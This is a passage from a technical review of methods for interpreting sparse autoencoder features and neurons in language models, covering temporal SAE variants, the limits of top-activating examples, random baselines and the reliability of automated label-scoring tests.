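P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

where z_t is the list of feature activations at token t and R is the sparsity penalty. Because the right-hand side is a product with one factor per token, the assumption is that knowing which features are on at one token gives no information about the next. It also implies that the number of active features needed to describe a vector stays about the same throughout a text. Lubana and colleagues found instead that the vectors' estimated number of dimensions grows steadily with position.

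This mismatch does not by itself prove a preference for local patterns. With equal activations, a feature that is on for 50 tokens in a row incurs the same penalty as one that is on at 50 scattered tokens, so the loss does not reward continuity. Standard SAEs also have some features that stay on for long stretches, such as the feature for French text in ContextBench.

Lubana and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing SAE activations with the model's own vectors. They split the vectors into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, then measured how closely each matched the activations of three standard kinds of SAE. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part. The SAEs clearly matched the fast part better, but the paper overstates the difference by calling them similar only to the fast part.

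Contextual information can also persist after a feature switches off. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a standard SAE feature fires, later vectors remain more aligned than usual with its direction. This effect fades more slowly in natural documents than in texts assembled from unrelated sentences, so it depends partly on the continuity of the document. A reader who sees only the tokens where the feature is on would miss this effect.

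### Features that cover longer stretches of text

Several new kinds of SAE try to capture this slower information, and they have different consequences for windows. Temporal SAEs, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, still compute activations at every token but set aside 20% of the features as high-level. Training encourages these features to have similar activations at neighbouring tokens, by adding a term of this form for each pair of neighbours:

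−log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)) ]

Here zᵢ is the list of high-level activations at one token, zᵢ′ is the list at the token before it, and s is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The sum runs over the pairs in a training batch, most of which come from other texts. The term is small when neighbouring tokens resemble each other more than they resemble other tokens in the batch. Without that comparison, features that never changed could satisfy the requirement.

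On Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE's high-level features changed less abruptly than the corresponding features of a comparison SAE (0.10 against 0.15, where lower is smoother), and reconstruction quality was the same. Simple classifiers using the Temporal SAE's activations were also better at identifying a passage's subject.

Windows on such features probably show more about a passage's subject and less about what activated the feature. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*, some features kept firing after the subject had changed. A window from the later text would not include the earlier passage that activated the feature.

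Luo and colleagues object that this approach fixes in advance which features should carry context. Their Persistent SAE instead learns a separate rate of decay for each feature:

h_t = λh_{t−1} + (1 − λ)a_t

The ordinary activation at the current token is a_t, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from h_t, a running state. When a feature's λ is near zero, h_t follows the current token, and as λ approaches 1, h_t changes more slowly. If λ is 0.99, the peak token and the ten before it supply only 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%, of the total weight in h_t for a long text. An ordinary window can still show where a_t is high, but it leaves out most of the text that may have produced h_t. Most of the learned features were fast, so this problem mainly affects the small group of slow ones.

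The method in *Priors in Time* divides each vector into two parts. An attention layer estimates the predictable part from earlier vectors, and a standard sparse encoder describes the novel part that remains. Lubana and colleagues call the method Temporal Feature Analysis in the 2025 version and a Temporal SAE in the 2026 conference version, but it is different from Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE. The predictable part scored 0.75 for similarity to the slow part of the model's vectors, about twice the score of standard SAEs. It also grouped the tokens of a story by event, while standard SAEs tended to group repeated words such as "and".

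Lubana and colleagues made ordinary dashboards for the novel features, with readable examples for categories such as optimism and slang. They studied the predictable part mainly by comparing tokens across a whole text. Windows are therefore still useful for the novel features, but they have the same weakness, because removing earlier text changes the prediction and what is left for the novel features to describe.

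Turn-averaged SAEs have no peak token. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the model's vectors over a whole turn, meaning one message in a conversation, and train an otherwise standard SAE on the averages. Averaging largely cancels out details that vary from token to token but preserves properties of the whole message. One test message wrongly states that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The active features Der and colleagues found in a standard SAE concerned digits and arithmetic rather than the mistake.

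When a language model judged which list of feature labels described a message more completely, the turn-averaged list won 87.9% of comparisons on average. This result depends on the judge. In a separate check of four judging set-ups, the win rate ranged from 49.1%, no better than chance, to 83.1%. The averaged features identified a particular message among ten with 73.9% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for the best standard version.

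Each turn-averaged feature has one activation for the whole message, so the natural example to show a reader is the whole message. This avoids having to choose where to cut within the message, but it doesn't show which words mattered. Earlier messages can still affect the activation, because the model processes them before it computes the vectors that are averaged.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) removes the influence of outside text by running each chunk of 32 to 512 tokens through the model separately before averaging. A reader who has the whole chunk therefore has all the text that could have affected the activation. In random samples of 1,000 features, 34.8% of those from the paper's Mean-Chunk SAE passed a test for a shared meaning that no simple surface pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait",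 Mean-Chunk features detected 66% of passages in which a plan changes course, while a standard SAE and a Temporal SAE each detected under 5%. The Temporal SAE did best on the original reasoning passages, which included the cues.

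## What the strongest activations and the chosen corpus leave out

Even windows that include all the text their peaks depend on can mislead readers if the activations or the corpus they come from are atypical.

### When the strongest examples are untypical

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens of a corpus. Its activation is 9 on the 200 tokens that are in contracts and 2 on the other 9,800, which are in other formal prose, such as minutes and official letters. The strongest windows all come from contracts, so almost any reader would label the feature "contracts".

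| Measure | Contracts | Other formal prose |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest windows | 100% | 0% |
| Active tokens | 2% | 98% |
| Total activation | 8.4% | 91.6% |
| Total squared activation | 29% | 71% |

The third row compares 200 × 9 = 1,800 with 9,800 × 2 = 19,600. The last row squares the activations, which gives strong ones extra weight. When a feature's direction has length one, the squared activation equals the squared length of what the feature adds to the rebuilt vector. Even on this measure, contracts account for less than a third of the feature's activity.

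The label's precision is 2% across all activations and 100% for those above 5. Both figures are correct, so precision means little without the range of activations it covers. A broader label, "formal prose, most strongly contracts", would fit all 10,000 tokens.

A reader shown 15 random activations would probably write "formal prose" and miss the contracts, on which the feature is most active, because the chance that the sample includes no contract is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. Interval sampling would show both the contracts and the other formal prose.

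### What weaker activations look like

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a milder version of this in a real feature. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature was active, ranging from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. But only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, so even the weakest activations were about 190 times richer in Arabic than the corpus. Most of the feature's total activation also came from Arabic text, whereas in the contract example most of it comes from text outside the label.

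Similarly, for a DNA sequence feature, all ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, while many weaker ones failed an automatic check. Some of those that failed may still have been DNA, because the check missed sequences that contained spaces or punctuation.

For more abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well each feature's label fitted about 1,000 active examples. The labels fitted strong activations closely and weaker ones less well. The strongest activations of a Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Weak activations of a "transit infrastructure" feature included mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The researchers had picked these features because they were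 easy to interpret, so labels may well fit other features less closely.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for weak activations, with different consequences for the label. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a feature may respond most to central examples and less to related ones. In either case the weak activations are informative, so the label should probably mention them. They could also be noise, caused by an imperfect SAE or by interference between directions that are not quite perpendicular. Or the label may be slightly wrong, and the weak activations could help correct it. The activations on through-holes, for instance, might mean that the feature represents a broader idea of passing through something.

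### Can weak activations be ignored?

Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about the weakest activations. They had seen that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the rebuilt vectors much less accurate, and they expected the largest activations to affect the model's behaviour most. That expectation is fairly safe for a single token. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation, although Bricken and colleagues concede that the argument for larger models is not conclusive. But across a whole corpus, many weak activations can add up to more than a few strong ones, as in the contract example.

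Recent evidence from neurons supports ignoring weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

This doesn't show that an SAE feature's weak activations are equally dispensable. An SAE leaves nearly all of its features at zero on any given token, so an activation of 2 in the contract example is already one of the few nonzero activations. An average loss is also little evidence of the effects on rare kinds of text.

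In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single job depends on how weak an activation one counts. A Donald Trump neuron also activates, more weakly, for MAGA hats and people associated with him, and a *Titanic* neuron does so for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata argues that these additional subjects are usually related to the main one. But other formal prose is also related to contracts, and "contracts" is still the wrong description for 98% of the contracts feature's activations.

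### Strong activations as reliable signs of a concept

Good evidence supports focusing on strong activations. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions researchers derive for a chosen concept, often from labelled examples. A token's score is the dot product of its internal vector with the concept's direction. Many tokens inside passages labelled with a concept scored no higher than tokens from unrelated text. On one image dataset, only about 40% of tokens within the concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens outside it, even at the best layer.

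The highest scores were much more informative. Goldberg and colleagues counted a concept as present if any token in the text or image scored above a threshold. They measured the results with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. This rule achieved an F1 of 0.45 on texts labelled by emotion, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative, and 0.64 on essays labelled by parts of an argument, compared with 0.55. Detection generally worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5–10% of in-concept activations, because lower thresholds let in too many unrelated tokens.

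Their explanation is that attention can widen the gaps between high scores. In a simplified layer, where every token can attend to every other, the score s_i of token i changes as follows:

s_i′ = s_i + λ Σ α_ij s_j, with α_ij proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j)

Here α_ij is the attention that token i gives token j, and λ and γ are positive constants. High-scoring tokens attend more to other high-scoring tokens, so they gain more. Suppose λ and γ are both 1, and a text has twenty tokens that score 0, one that scores 1 and one that scores 2. After one step, the scores are about 0.14, 1.58 and 3.42. The gaps between successive scores were both 1, but the upper gap is now 1.84 and the lower one 1.44. Repeating the step many times would eventually even out the relative differences among the high scores, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers for this to happen.

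This is consistent with the contract example. With a threshold of 5, the invented feature is a perfect sign that a token is in a contract, yet "contracts" misdescribes nearly all of its activations. Goldberg and colleagues start from a concept already marked in the data and ask which activations reveal it, whereas a person who labels a feature starts from the activations and looks for a description that covers them. Strong activations can reveal a marked concept very well without showing which description covers the feature's activations.

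The advantage of strong activations was also much less clear for SAE features. Goldberg and colleagues chose the best-performing SAE feature for each labelled concept and applied the same rule. On the emotion texts, using the strongest token gave an F1 of 0.389, and averaging over all tokens gave 0.386. Detection worked about equally well whether the threshold admitted a small or a large share of in-concept activations. They suggest that the sparsity penalty in SAE training suppresses weak responses and shrinks the rest, which leaves less contrast between strong and moderate activations. High precision in the top range has to be measured for each SAE feature, not assumed from the results for concept vectors.

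### The same neuron in different corpora

The strongest activations in one corpus may be unremarkable in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a Google language model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of from left to right. The collections were questions from the website Quora, passages from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each neuron in the final layer, the researchers looked at the ten sentences that activated it most in a given collection.

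Among Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, some described people taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who had seen only one collection would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

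Other neurons also showed more than one pattern. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 randomly chosen neurons, and the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar subjects or forms have similar vectors, so the ten farthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. The collections also occupy different regions, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its vector. Changing the collection therefore changes which group of similar sentences lies farthest along a given direction.

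Selecting only the strongest activations made this worse. When the researchers compared a neuron's top-ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron less strongly than every top-ten sentence from the other. A label based on the weaker activations therefore describes sentences that would not have made the top ten if the researchers had combined the collections.

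Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some patterns did carry over between corpora. They checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In the novels, this happened for 27.0% of word-neuron pairs. For 5.9% of pairs, the word became steadily more common in both the novels and the question-answering passages, or steadily less common in both. This is about twice the rate expected by chance if the two collections were unrelated. A direction can therefore have a meaning that holds across corpora, but identifying such meanings requires more than one corpus.

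### Modes and rare kinds of text

The Goodfire study gives a more favourable picture of neurons, partly because it defines their meaning differently. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output. They then group the neuron's activations into modes, which are sets of cases where it plays the same role in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The three patterns for BERT's neuron 221 could therefore count as one mode if the same parts of the model drove the neuron and used its output in all three, however different the sentences look.

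Researchers can find a mode only if it appears in the corpus. Goodfire describes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. If a mode like this accounted for one in 500 of a neuron's activations, a random set of 15 activating windows would miss it about 97% of the time, and a corpus with few weather reports might contain no examples of it.

Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of the neurons. A model given a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. Activations predicted from the descriptions also repaired 73% of the restorable damage from removing a neuron. These tests are much stricter than checking whether a description fits a set of windows. But a description that left out a rare mode could still do well on the first test, because few of the test passages would involve that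 mode.

In a third test, the descriptions helped a model write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence for the descriptions. It also means that, as in ContextBench, the top corpus windows did not contain the strongest triggers.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the Goodfire results came from, arguing that interpretability is most useful for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreak attempts, system prompts, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely. It reports no failures on such texts, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but does not show that the descriptions fail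 there.

### What random directions and random models produce

Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators also judged the top sentences for random directions in BERT's vectors, as well as sets of sentences drawn at random.

| Sentences shown | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

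The annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, so they were not just seeing patterns everywhere. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons. A coherent set of top sentences was therefore evidence that BERT places similar sentences together, not that the neuron was a meaningful unit. The samples were small and all came from one model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, went further by randomising the language model itself. They trained SAEs on the internal vectors of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of the same models. One version used the weights from before any training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, though one of these kept the trained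 vectors for the input tokens. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label from active examples and then tried to recognise correctly marked tokens using that label. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The random version may have scored higher than the control because a random network still gives a particular token a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn to detect that token even though the network has learned nothing.

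To see whether the features were alike in other ways, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

Here p_v is token v's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. H is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it is spread equally over four. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the random models, H tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, so their features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

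This fits the main objection to the result, which a commenter raised in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier version of the paper. The commenter argued that single-token features are the easiest kind to label, so similar scores reveal a weakness in the scoring method, not in SAEs. They also pointed to a feature that tracks position in a text, which they said would not appear in an SAE for a random model.

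Bricken and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2023 with their own randomised one-layer model. Besides single-token features, they found features they could not make much sense of, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as code. Heap and colleagues largely accept this position. They claim only that a good average score does not show that SAEs learn something beyond what a random network provides, not that SAEs learn nothing more.

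### Freezing parts of the SAE

The remaining option is to keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does this with three baselines, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stays at least 0.8. The frozen encoder fixes the random weights that determine what each feature responds to. In each case, the rest of the SAE trains normally.

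The researchers labelled 200 randomly chosen features per SAE, using up to 15 of each feature's top sequences. They tested each label on 50 sequences that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 that did not. Labels for one fully trained SAE averaged 90% accuracy, and those for its soft-frozen counterpart averaged 88%. The soft-frozen features had plausible labels too, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

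The paper also reports, for the same SAE design, how much of the variance in the model's vectors each version explained and how each version performed on two other tests. The probing test measures how accurately the single most relevant feature classifies a text, for example by language. The editing test measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

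| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across their models and layers, with three runs of each version, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, and it explained significantly more variance in all 30.

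The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with the meaningful direction, probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68.

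The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for activating windows because the encoder determines when a feature is active. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn sensible triggers for random directions. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Random triggers therefore produce some easily labelled features, but probably far fewer than training does.

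Tests of single SAE features may be unfair if features carry meaning in groups. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer features one at a time. They also tested groups of five, where the best frozen version scored between 3.0% and 7.9% below the trained SAE. They call these gaps small, but in one case the frozen version's accuracy was 0.797 compared with 0.849 for the trained SAE, so it made about a third more errors.

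In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, did better. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike those of real language, but the experiment still shows that an SAE can reconstruct vectors well using the wrong features.

The tests may also be part of the problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, the suite behind several of these comparisons. Two measures failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them, though Korznikov and colleagues did not rely on either. The others were also noisy and had trouble distinguishing between SAEs. If a test has trouble separating good SAEs from bad ones, similar scores for trained and frozen SAEs are weaker evidence about the SAEs.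 Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

### What a coherent set of windows proves

A coherent set of windows always supports a modest claim about triggers: these inputs activated the feature, and they have something in common. Whether it also suggests that the feature is a meaningful unit depends on how often an arbitrary one would look just as good. That comparison is a ratio:

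(share of real units with coherent windows) ÷ (share of random units with coherent windows)

BERT's neurons produced patterns at a rate of 0.80 and random directions at 0.82, a ratio of about 1, so finding a pattern is almost no evidence that a neuron is special. If random directions had produced patterns only as often as random sentences did, at a rate of 0.14, the ratio would have been about 5.7, and a pattern would have been fairly strong evidence. Researchers can estimate the ratio for their own features by making windows for random units from the same corpus, mixing them with the real ones, and having someone label both without knowing which is which.

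The right comparison also depends on what the windows have in common. If every window for a supposed apology feature contains "sorry", an SAE trained on a random network could produce the same kind of set. Windows that contain apologies in many different words, such as "my fault" and "I regret", would be much harder to get from a random network. A random direction in a trained model might still produce them, because trained models place sentences with similar meanings close together.

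## Checking a label on new text for false alarms and misses

Suppose a feature's windows contain apologies worded in many different ways, and a researcher labels the feature "apology". To check the label, the researcher runs the model on 120,000 new texts, 120 of which contain an apology. The feature fires on 50 of the texts, and 48 of those contain an apology.

| | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
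| Apology | 48 | 72 |
| No apology | 2 | 119,878 |

The two texts that activate the feature without containing an apology are false alarms, and the 72 apologies on which it stays off are misses. Precision is 48/50, or 0.96, and sensitivity is 48/120, or 0.40. Activating windows all come from the "Feature on" column, so reading all 50 texts can reveal the two false alarms but none of the 72 misses.

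Both numbers depend on the sample. A collection of business letters might contain only the kinds of apology that the feature detects, which would raise the feature's sensitivity. Precision also depends on how common apologies are. In a set of 120 apologies and 120 other texts, this feature would probably have no false alarms, so its precision would be 1.

Researchers who treat the label as a prediction of when the feature fires swap the names of the two measures, so they would give this label a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.40.

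### Predicting activations from a label

Researchers rarely have counts like these, because nobody has marked every apology in a large corpus. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used a language model to do the checking, in a method called simulation. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote a label. Then, working from the label alone, it predicted the neuron's activation at every token of some further texts. The score is the correlation between the real and predicted activations:

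r = Σ(a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √[Σ(a_t − ā)² × Σ(p_t − p̄)²]

Here a_t is the real activation at token t, p_t is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The sums run over every token in every text. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the neuron's activations scores about 0.

Bills and colleagues scored labels for all 307,200 neurons in the model. In its summary, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. It also warns that even a high-scoring label could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the label only describes a correlation.

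The method's main weakness is its choice of texts. Each score came from ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but only a text containing "2001" can expose the error. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that five random texts include one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the label could get a perfect score.

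*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a case from the work of Bills and colleagues in which a neuron fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" gets a high score. The label scores well because all the strongly activating texts contain "stop" and the random ones probably don't. A label that is too narrow is easier to catch. If it covered only "don't stop", any activating text with "can't stop" would count against it.

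Mixing strong and random texts also lets a predictor get some of the score without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) sampled 400 of the neurons, for which GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160. The published files list the five strongest texts first, and a rule that used only this order, predicting more activity in the first five texts than in the others, reached 0.227. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, so that figure is somewhat inflated, but a positive simulation score is still weak evidence that the label is right about individual words.

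### Errors in high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. To look for misses, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and to put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To look for false alarms, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the label. They then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the rest.

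The neurons stayed off for about a third of the words that their labels covered (average sensitivity 0.64), and about half of the words that activated them did not fit the labels (average precision 0.50). Huang and colleagues treat the label as the prediction, so they call the 0.64 precision and the 0.50 recall. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words did not fire for "magenta".

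These labels were still much better than chance, since labels taken from other neurons matched almost nothing. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing. Weak activations tend to fit labels less well than strong ones, so a higher threshold would probably have raised precision. It would not have reduced the misses, because a neuron whose activation doesn't exceed zero can't exceed a higher threshold.

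Among the 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores did not have fewer errors (correlation −0.1). All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range can hide a relationship. Still, the ranking would not have helped a researcher choose among these top-scoring labels.

### Sorting texts with a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced simulation with simpler tests. They argue that a label should mainly predict whether a feature is on, not how strongly it activates, because SAE features are off at nearly every token.

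In their detection test, a language model acting as judge sees the label and five short texts, and answers 1 or 0 for each text depending on whether it fits. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text also have double angle brackets around them, and the judge decides whether every bracketed token fits the label. The brackets surround active tokens in activating texts and other tokens in the rest. The judge never sees the activations themselves. For both tests, the score can be written as

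score = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

so that guessing scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts and 100 others for each feature. They drew ten activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength, so a label that fits only the strongest ones loses points.

The median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while labels assigned to the wrong features scored 0.51 on both, so the scores depend on the label. SAE features also scored significantly higher than neurons. However, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random networks can get similar scores.

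Testing on weaker activations shows what a label written from the top windows alone can miss. For one feature, such a label described buffers that separate or protect things, and scored 0.74 on detection. A label written from a wider sample also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. For another feature, the top windows gave the better label. They were clearly about food and leftovers, and the resulting label scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

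Detection and fuzzing can give very different scores for the same label. One feature's label, about verbs "that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When brackets surrounded "is" or "is needed", the judge could match the words to the label. Without brackets, the label was too vague about context for the judge to tell which of the many texts containing such verbs would activate the feature.

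### Why random negatives make the test easy

Neither test is good at finding misses if the non-activating texts, or negatives, are random. Suppose a researcher tests the "apology" label on the 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not. Boggust and colleagues used sets of this size, with 32 tokens per text. A perfect judge accepts 48 of the activating texts, or 0.96. Only 72 of the 119,950 texts that did not activate the feature contain an apology, so the chance that the random 50 include even one is about 3%. The judge will therefore nearly always reject all 50, giving the label a score of 0.98 even though the feature misses 60% of apologies.

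Paulo and colleagues recognise this problem. Most features in their study were active in less than 0.1% of the data, so the word that triggers a feature is unlikely to appear in a random negative. The test then can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in a particular context. They suggest drawing negatives from texts that activate features with similar directions. For the "don't stop" neuron, texts about stopping would quickly show that "stop" is too broad a label. A more deliberate way to make the test hard is to use matched negatives, which share an activating text's cues but lack the labelled concept.

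In fuzzing, the number of bracketed tokens can also reveal the correct answer. Chen examined the fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. The software that built these tests bracketed only the more strongly active tokens in activating texts. But it set the number of brackets in the negatives by counting all active tokens, so the negatives had more bracketed tokens on average (3.6 compared with 1.9). A rule that was given the number of bracketed tokens in the negatives, and used only the count, scored 0.969, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. On 500 further features, a rule that was not given this number scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

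Chen found no sign that the judges were counting brackets, and removing this cue did not change the scores of the one judge tested. Still, a fuzzing score of 0.85 is not impressive by itself, since a rule that ignores the label can beat it. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule beside every score. The results don't show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong.

### How stable the scores are

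A single feature's score can also change a lot when the researcher repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Across two language models and four kinds of score, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the design of the SAE. Detection was the most stable score. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and even rewording a label without changing its meaning could move its score considerably.

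This instability doesn't show up in averages. Across four corpora, the mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But when the researchers drew a new set of examples from the same corpus, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. A feature may really be specific to one kind of text, which would explain some differences between corpora but not between two draws from the same corpus. A detection score is therefore better evidence about a large group of features than about the single feature a researcher wants to name.

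### Features that dominate the activity

Zhang and Wang describe a more extreme problem with negatives. They imagine a feature that fires on two unrelated subjects, Socrates and Los Angeles, which together activate it on 0.01% of tokens. About 90% of random 1,000-token samples would contain neither subject. In those samples, every correct answer would be "off", so a label that mentions only Socrates would get a perfect score, as would almost any other label for something rare.

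This argument applies to test sets drawn entirely at random, but not to the detection test of Paulo and colleagues, which always includes activating texts. If half of those texts mentioned Los Angeles, the Socrates label would fail on that half.

Zhang and Wang's alternative is Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). In each question, the judge sees the label and three examples, one each from the feature's high, medium and low activations, and ranks them by activation strength. The score is the share of questions with all three in the right order, so random guessing gives about 17%. Unlike detection, DAME tests whether the label predicts activation strength, but it doesn't measure how often the feature fails to activate when the labelled concept appears in new text.

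DAME also separates features by how much of the SAE's activity they account for. The dominance of feature i at a token is

ρ_i = f_i / Σ f_j

where f_i is its activation and the sum runs over all features. If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang average this over many tokens, divide the features into four equal groups and sample from each. A plain average over features would give little weight to the few that a researcher meets most often when looking at what is active in a text. In the SAEs they examined, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation, out of thousands of features.

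Across the SAEs tested, labels for the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It was about 5 percentage points for TopK SAEs. For Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, it was not significant and slightly favoured the dominant features.

The judge was Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, and Zhang and Wang acknowledge that any score of this kind is limited by its judge. They therefore also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, which needed no judge. In these SAEs too, the dominant features were less likely to fire within a single concept. Zhang and Wang call this a failure mode, which seems too strong for a gap of 2.3 points, but it is a good reason not to assume that the dominant features have the most reliable labels.

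### Testing for misses with newly written text

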